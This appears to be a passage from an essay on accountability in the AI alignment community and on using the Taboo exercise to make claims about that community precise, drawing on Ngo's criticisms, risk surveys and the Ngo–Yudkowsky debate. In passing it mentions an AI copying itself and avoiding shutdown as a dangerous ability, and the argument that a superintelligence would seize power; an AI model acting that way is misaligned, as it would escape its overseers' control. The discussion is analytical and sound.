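Feinberg's case resembles the situation on an AI company's safety team, where the first person to criticise the company in public risks their career and the others risk much less. Held's first case is a weaker comparison because an assault on a train is obvious, while alignment researchers disagreed in good faith about whether OpenAI was dangerous and whether they would do more good inside it.

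Ngo's strongest argument comes from Held's second case. In the late 2010s the field was small, many of its members knew one another, and they shared a forum and a main funder, so they were far better placed than strangers on a train to agree on a rule. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* proposes that, because money and prestige already favour work on capabilities, people should demand an overwhelming case for such work, not just a plausible one. Conjecture still answered the existing arguments one by one, partly because it expected the community to react badly otherwise. People could have adopted this rule without a leader, but the blame for failing to organise falls most heavily on those with the standing to call others together, and hardly at all on a doctoral student who read the forum.

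*Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* questions whether the community had much power to use. It lists six struggles inside OpenAI, from Elon Musk's departure to the fight over making the company fully for-profit, and says that people concerned with safety won only two. The second win required pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and the attorneys general of two states. If safety-minded staff need to be half of a company to win such a fight but make up only 5%, demanding accountability will mostly reveal how weak they are. Other companies were also close behind the three leaders. In July 2024, a model that Meta gave away was one point behind Anthropic's best on one index of capability, so a pact among the three might not have held the others back.

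The post suggests pledges that take effect only once enough people have signed. This would solve Feinberg's problem, since nobody would have to act before the others. But a similar pledge to march in Washington needed 100,000 signers and had 1,221 in August 2026.

Lack of power is a good defence for researchers accused of failing to stop the AI race. It is a much weaker defence for those who joined the race, because anyone who worked on ChatGPT could have declined. It also doesn't fully excuse those who stayed silent, since a person can object without expecting to succeed.

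*Pragmatisation the way forward* rejects Ngo's remedy of better community norms as a turn inwards. It argues that the community should "get real, and resource appropriately", which also assumes that somebody can make decisions for the community. Ngo asks for less than his title and his critics suggest. He wants individuals to hold people accountable by demanding honest public conversations, then using what they learn to decide whom to work for and whom to fund.

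### The charges with the actor named

Others can check Ngo's claims when he names a person. He first accused Amodei of being unwilling to hold back even a paper that showed how language models improve with size and did much to convince other researchers that human-level AI was plausible. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and Ngo retracted the charge. He also writes that he could not find any public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from Christiano's time there, though he understands that Christiano privately opposed the push for larger models. Ngo thinks the lack of public criticism let people take Christiano's good judgement as evidence for the company's strategy. He adds that he and most of the other alignment researchers there did no better. This narrower charge is plausible, and it applies most to the few people whose opinions carried weight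 outside the company.

The companies are responsible for the products. OpenAI chose to release ChatGPT, and all three companies did work that made their chatbots more useful and described it as alignment research. Ngo notes that some people defended language models as safer than AI trained by trial and error, then added a form of trial and error themselves by using human feedback. Since this happened at all three companies, he concludes that the argument was insincere. But human feedback was useful, so three competitors would probably all have adopted it whatever they believed. The fact that they all used it is therefore weak evidence about their employees' motives.

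Some of the silence was also company policy. A commenter who worked in DeepMind's communications and policy group from 2018 recalls that the group coached researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Relaxing this policy took months of argument inside the company. The commenter blames middle managers who knew too little about the technology, not the company's leaders. An outsider could easily have mistaken the resulting silence for timidity in the alignment community.

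The charge against Open Philanthropy holds up best because it is clear who made the decision. Open Philanthropy formally decided to give OpenAI $30 million, had other uses for the money, and published its reasons. It also disclosed that two of OpenAI's researchers were its own technical advisers. Ngo calculates that the grant was more than a fifth of all the charitable money OpenAI ever received. Whether the grant was a mistake still depends on what OpenAI would have done without it and the board seat that came with it.

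People can stop following a norm, even though nobody can punish the norm itself. Ngo's evidence includes an admission about his own conduct. Before ChatGPT was released, Adam Shimi wrote one of the few posts about why the community hardly ever criticised the companies. Ngo recently found that he had voted it down as strongly as the site allowed, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. His vote is an example of how the norm worked, though it doesn't show how common the fear was. Each person who acted like this is responsible for a small part of the effect. The norm has since weakened, as the public resignations of the autumn show.

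Praise also needs a named actor. Ngo credits Anthropic for not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT, which lost the company an early lead. Amodei confirmed this in an interview, though one reader wanted to hear it from someone with less at stake. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague did something similar on a smaller scale. In early 2023 its members realized that language models would perform better if they could write out their reasoning, and kept quiet to avoid speeding up AI. The group received almost no credit and struggled to raise money and keep staff. Someone suggested that researchers publish such ideas in coded form and reveal them once others have caught up. Another commenter had considered this, but thought it would take too much work to prove that an unused idea had been a good one.

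## Replacing the phrase: the Taboo exercise and its limits

Ngo's charges were easier to check when he named a person or a company instead of the whole community. LessWrong users have an exercise for getting this kind of precision. They call it Taboo, after a party game in which one player has to make another guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. LessWrong's *Rationalist Taboo* describes the exercise, in which people ban a word and all its synonyms so that they have to spell out what they mean by it.

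### How Taboo works

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the exercise in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*. In his example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. They seem to contradict each other until they have to stop using the word "sound". Albert then says the tree makes the air vibrate, Barry says nobody hears it, and each can accept what the other says. If they started to argue about vibrations, they could ban that word too and talk about pressure waves.

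A shared word can also hide a real disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would say artificial intelligence was coming within thirty years, and that they would congratulate themselves on their consensus. If they had to describe what they expected to see without using "artificial intelligence" or words like "computers" and "think", they might find they expected very different things. People who all say they support the alignment community could likewise have very different things in mind.

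Yudkowsky also forbids coining a new name for the old idea. *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, published the next day, compares this to renaming the cities on a map instead of zooming in. In its example, someone who goes to "school" for an "education" may not notice that they spend the day listening to things they already know. But the rule is hard to follow. When Yudkowsky redescribed a baseball as a leather-covered spheroid, a commenter objected that "spheroid" was a synonym for "ball".

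### Chalmers's method of elimination

Philosophers have a similar tool. David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls it the method of elimination and uses it to find out whether people disagree about the world or only about words:

1. Bar the disputed term.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
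3. If there is one, the dispute was not only about words. If there isn't, it probably was.

Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, so their dispute is real. If they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they will have trouble finding anything else to disagree about once they drop the word. Many disputes are partly real and partly about the word. Chalmers suggests testing whether a new disagreement is part of the original one by asking whether reasonable people who settled the new one, either way, would then agree about the original too.

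He allows people to replace a disputed word with new names for its different meanings, which Yudkowsky forbids. Two people arguing about what freedom is can replace the word with "freedom-1", the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom-2", the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices, and then see whether they disagree about either. Each name stands for a description that both people know, so confusion is much less likely.

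Chalmers grants that words sometimes matter in themselves. A court has to decide what counts as murder, and calling an act torture changes how people respond to it. The word "alignment" matters in this way when a foundation reserves money for alignment research, because the definition determines who can apply. An argument about which definition would do the most good can therefore be substantive.

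The method doesn't work for some concepts. Suppose a follower of Kant judges an act by whether it obeys a moral rule, while a consequentialist judges it by its results. If they can't say "right", they will argue about what people "ought" to do. If they can't use any moral word, they may agree on everything they can still say about the act and still disagree. Chalmers thinks they have run out of vocabulary, not that they were arguing about words, and he calls such a concept "bedrock". Consciousness may be another, since two people could agree on everything else about a mouse and still disagree about whether it has experiences.

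Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal philosophical dispute is to declare it over. People who mistake a bedrock dispute for a verbal one may therefore end it without resolving it.

"The alignment community" is not a bedrock concept. Chalmers says that if two people agree on everything else about an object and still argue over whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word. Likewise, two people who agree on who works where, what each person believes, who pays them and whom they know have no facts left to dispute about who belongs to the community. But some claims about the community do involve bedrock concepts. For example, Ngo says it has lost the moral right to seek power, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on everything its members did.

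### The campaign against "outside view"

People who write about AI risk have already tried this exercise on one of their own favourite terms, "the outside view". In forecasting, the term originally meant judging how likely something is by how often similar things have happened in the past. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complained that it had come to mean almost anything. From his memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed eight uses, including extending a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He also listed seven uses of the opposite term, "inside view", and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both lists.

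He guessed that only about 20% of people who said "outside view" were comparing similar cases. The others were giving their intuitions the reputation of a method they had not used. Similarly, a writer who attributes a view held at MIRI to the alignment community makes it sound like the considered opinion of a whole field.

Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using both terms permanently and offered replacements such as "trend extrapolation", "deference" and "wild guess". Some of the replacements had the same problem. One reader of his draft pointed out that "on priors" is about as vague as "on the outside view", and Kokotajlo warned that people who say "my model is" sometimes only mean "I think".

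A critical reviewer later wrote that Kokotajlo had misunderstood the exercise. In the reviewer's view, Taboo is meant to remind people why they formed a concept and to show whether breaking it down helps them think, after which they can use the word again. The reviewer also remembered the slogan "taboo the outside view" mostly doing harm in conversations. Kokotajlo replied that other people had found it helpful, and that ideally somebody would run a poll. Another reader kept using both terms, finding it useful to distinguish reasoning about patterns from reasoning about mechanisms.

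Everyone was relying on memory, so we can't tell from the episode whether the ban did any good. But the reviewer's milder advice, to stop and consider saying something more specific, would have addressed most of Kokotajlo's complaints. It also seems a better policy than a ban for the phrase "the alignment community", which is harmless in many sentences.

### Three sentences without the phrase

To apply Taboo to a claim about the alignment community, a writer has to say whom they mean, exactly what those people believe or did, why, and what the evidence is.

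The first example is "The alignment community thinks AI will probably kill everyone." One honest replacement is:

In a 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if anybody built it now, because almost any goal would give it a reason to take power and nobody knows how to give it the right goal. At a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, 59 people answered a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and nine of them said 70% or more.

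The original is true of Yudkowsky and Soares but false of most people in that survey. It is false even of the typical member of a group recruited for being concerned about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the 11 concerned experts gave a median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 of 25% at the start of the project and 20% at the end. Moderate worry doesn't distinguish alignment researchers from everyone else either. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of AI experts gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance.

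"Kill everyone" also needs replacing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome of some kind. The book's claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person who accepts it but expects governments to prevent that could consistently put the chance of extinction at 10%.

The original sentence may also have started as a claim about what *could* happen. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, explains the difference between "could" and "will" with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. People could reasonably say one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether one could. A minister who hears that researchers think AI could kill everyone, but remembers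 that they think it will, has confused the two.

The second sentence is "The alignment community is not working on alignment." This was roughly the original claim of the *PSA* post. Here "alignment" has to go as well, and the sentence turns into two:

Nguyen and Barnett, who work on AI safety themselves, could name only a few places where people work directly on making a superintelligent AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Most people in AI safety do something else, such as testing models or working on policy.

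> Nobody in AI safety is working on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend.

The first claim is probably true, although it rests on a list that two people wrote quickly. The second claim is false, because Christiano's few hundred researchers do that.

The dispute over *PSA* was not only verbal by Chalmers's test, because the two sides can still disagree, without using the word "alignment", about whether methods developed on today's models will work on superintelligence. But settling that question might not end the dispute, since Christiano might still call the research alignment even if both sides agreed that the methods will fail.

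The third sentence, "The alignment community sped up AI", also makes two claims:

> Christiano and other researchers at OpenAI developed ways of training AI on human feedback, as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. Their colleagues built WebGPT, which they defended as a way to make models more honest, and ChatGPT drew on both lines of work.

> AI became as capable as it is now sooner than it would have if these people had done something else.

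Published papers and the recollections of people who were there support the first claim well. The second compares the real world with one that nobody can observe. It may be true, but readers of Ngo's posts gave reasons to doubt it, such as the number of other companies close behind. "Sped up" makes the comparison easy to miss, because it sounds like something a witness could have seen.

The rewritten version also leaves out most of the people accused in the original, including MIRI's theorists and everyone who joined the field after ChatGPT came out. It can't settle whether the OpenAI researchers acted wrongly, because someone could accept both claims and still think the researchers made a reasonable bet.

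### Whether clearer terms settle disagreements

The Forecasting Research Institute's project is the most careful test of whether people who disagree about AI risk can reach agreement through discussion. It brought together 11 experts concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned experts came mostly through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the wider effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

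Vague terms don't explain the two groups' disagreement. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well.

They hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, which closed about a fifth of the gap, but three of the six people in that group who lowered their estimates said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the discussions. One of the best questions the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding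 shutdown. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

More precise questions showed where the concerned group and the sceptics disagreed. Both thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included disasters such as the loss of half the population or very low well-being, the median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They disagreed mostly about the speed of change and how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone.

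The project had no comparison group that argued without careful definitions, so it can't show how much the definitions helped. The organisers also chose people who disagreed strongly, who were less likely to converge than two ordinary researchers. Still, if confusion over terms had caused most of the disagreement, eight weeks of arguing with careful definitions should have reduced it more.

In a more detailed example from inside the alignment community, Ngo and Yudkowsky carried out Taboo almost perfectly and still disagreed. In 2021 they held a long written debate about how difficult alignment would be, and that September Ngo circulated a summary of his views for comment. Yudkowsky asked what Ngo meant by an "oracle" AI, arguing that an AI that only makes plans becomes an agent as soon as someone connects its output to a motor. Ngo rewrote the passage without the word, but Yudkowsky replied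 that his objection applied just as much to "AIs that answer questions".

Another apparent disagreement shrank. Ngo expected AI that was still far from general intelligence to surpass people at proving theorems and many other tasks, and he thought Yudkowsky did not. Yudkowsky said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing molecular machines. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not favor either view, although someone who knew only Ngo's summary of the disagreement might take it as evidence for Ngo's.

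Yudkowsky did change his mind a little about how difficult a worldwide ban on AI would be, after Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that the supply of advanced chips depends on ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that print them. He then thought controlling AI chips might take international cooperation on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second. To make the question concrete, the two of them imagined aliens seizing ASML and its suppliers, and agreed that the world could rebuild them in ten years but not in two.

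The exchange also exposed a limit that the 2008 essays don't discuss, which is that people have a reason to stay vague when they believe a description is dangerous. Ngo wanted to know which abilities Yudkowsky thought existing systems lacked. Yudkowsky refused to list them because a correct list would help people build what he feared.

Later research suggests the same. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed prominent optimists' and pessimists' arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It concluded that they disagree mainly about causes, forecasts and what intelligence and control are, rather than morals. Taboo could help directly with disagreements about what intelligence and control are, but people need evidence to address those about causes and forecasts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done research with their opponents, not particularly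 on AI, whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, often because they had learned when each side's theory holds. These are self-reports, and people may like to think of themselves as open-minded.

On this evidence, clearer terms seldom lead opponents to agree, though they can help other people understand what the argument is about. That is often enough for a claim about the alignment community, since the reader usually wants to know who believes something and can learn that even if the people concerned still disagree.

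### Objections to banning the phrase

A writer who gives up "the alignment community" can easily replace it with another vague term, such as "the field", "safety people" or "we". "We" may be the worst of these, because it makes the writer sound like an authorised spokesperson. Casper's "frontier companies and allies" was better but still left open who the allies were. It helps to ask whether the people a sentence covers could confirm or deny it from facts about themselves. Christiano can say whether he worked on human feedback, but a possible "ally" would first need to know whether the word includes them.

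Writers don't always have to name individuals. "OpenAI released ChatGPT" is clear enough, because a company can decide to release a product. Naming people can also make criticism harder. A junior researcher may be willing to write that the community was timid, but not that a particular manager was, and might write nothing if required to give the name. That researcher could instead describe the conduct and the kind of job, for example by writing that safety staff at the leading companies rarely criticised their employers in public.

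Taboo also takes time. The first sentence above grew from nine words to more than eighty. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it takes more effort than defining one's terms, and added that "you get what you pay for". Sometimes the effort achieves little. One request to taboo the word "weird" turned into a long argument about what "taboo" meant, and a moderator had to lock the thread. The effort is easier to justify when a decision depends on the claim than when the phrase only gives background.

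A more serious worry is that people can ban words to obstruct. Alicorn's *Expressive Vocabulary*, a 2018 LessWrong post, says that nobody should take away another person's words "without suitable replacement". If a friend avoids a dip because it is "full of chemicals", replying that everything is a chemical doesn't help. The friend means something that English has no better word for, and the listener knows roughly what it is. Similarly, if a grandmother bans "technology" from the dinner table, nobody really thinks she means the table itself. Alicorn sets a very high standard for a replacement and thinks people are entitled to reject one for being a syllable longer.

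Vague words can also work well. People understand "it's cold, bring a jacket" without agreeing on a temperature. Similarly, someone who hears that the alignment community is worried about a new model usually knows well enough who is worried, and a company that responded by demanding a list of names would be changing the subject.

This objection holds when the listener is pretending to be confused. It is weaker when the listener really doesn't know, as Byrnes didn't when he asked Casper whom he was arguing against. Writers can avoid most of the problem by applying Taboo to their own drafts, because doing so obstructs nobody.

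Newcomers, funders and officials need a short name for the people who work on these problems. A commenter on *Replace the Symbol with the Substance* defended ordinary nouns on similar grounds. People know from the word "baseball" what the object is for, and the word still applies when a manufacturer changes the design, so nobody has to explain every new ball. Precise terms can also create barriers. A commenter on *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* warned that a group whose members talk in unexplained jargon looks "inaccessible and elitist" to outsiders. The phrase "the Constellation cluster" won't help an official who has just learned what alignment is. But Taboo forbids jargon too. A description that follows the rule, such as "people who test AI models for the British government", is longer than a technical label, but anyone can understand it.

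Finally, if writers keep using more precise labels, such as "the MIRI cluster" and "the prosaic cluster", researchers may start to defend their cluster's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute found some reason to worry about this, since for both its groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The organisers thought this was more likely to be because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as evidence than because they want to fit in. Either way, telling people who their peers are could affect what they believe.

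The institute's labels were misleading too. One of its "sceptics" objected to being contrasted with the "risk-concerned" camp, because they had always been concerned about the risk. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. The organisers wrote that the groups were "not monoliths", since their members disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were.

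Writers can reduce this danger if they describe people by what they said or did, and when. "The nine people who said 70% or more in February 2026" is clumsy, but it leaves any of the nine free to change their mind in March, and nobody is likely to build an identity around it.
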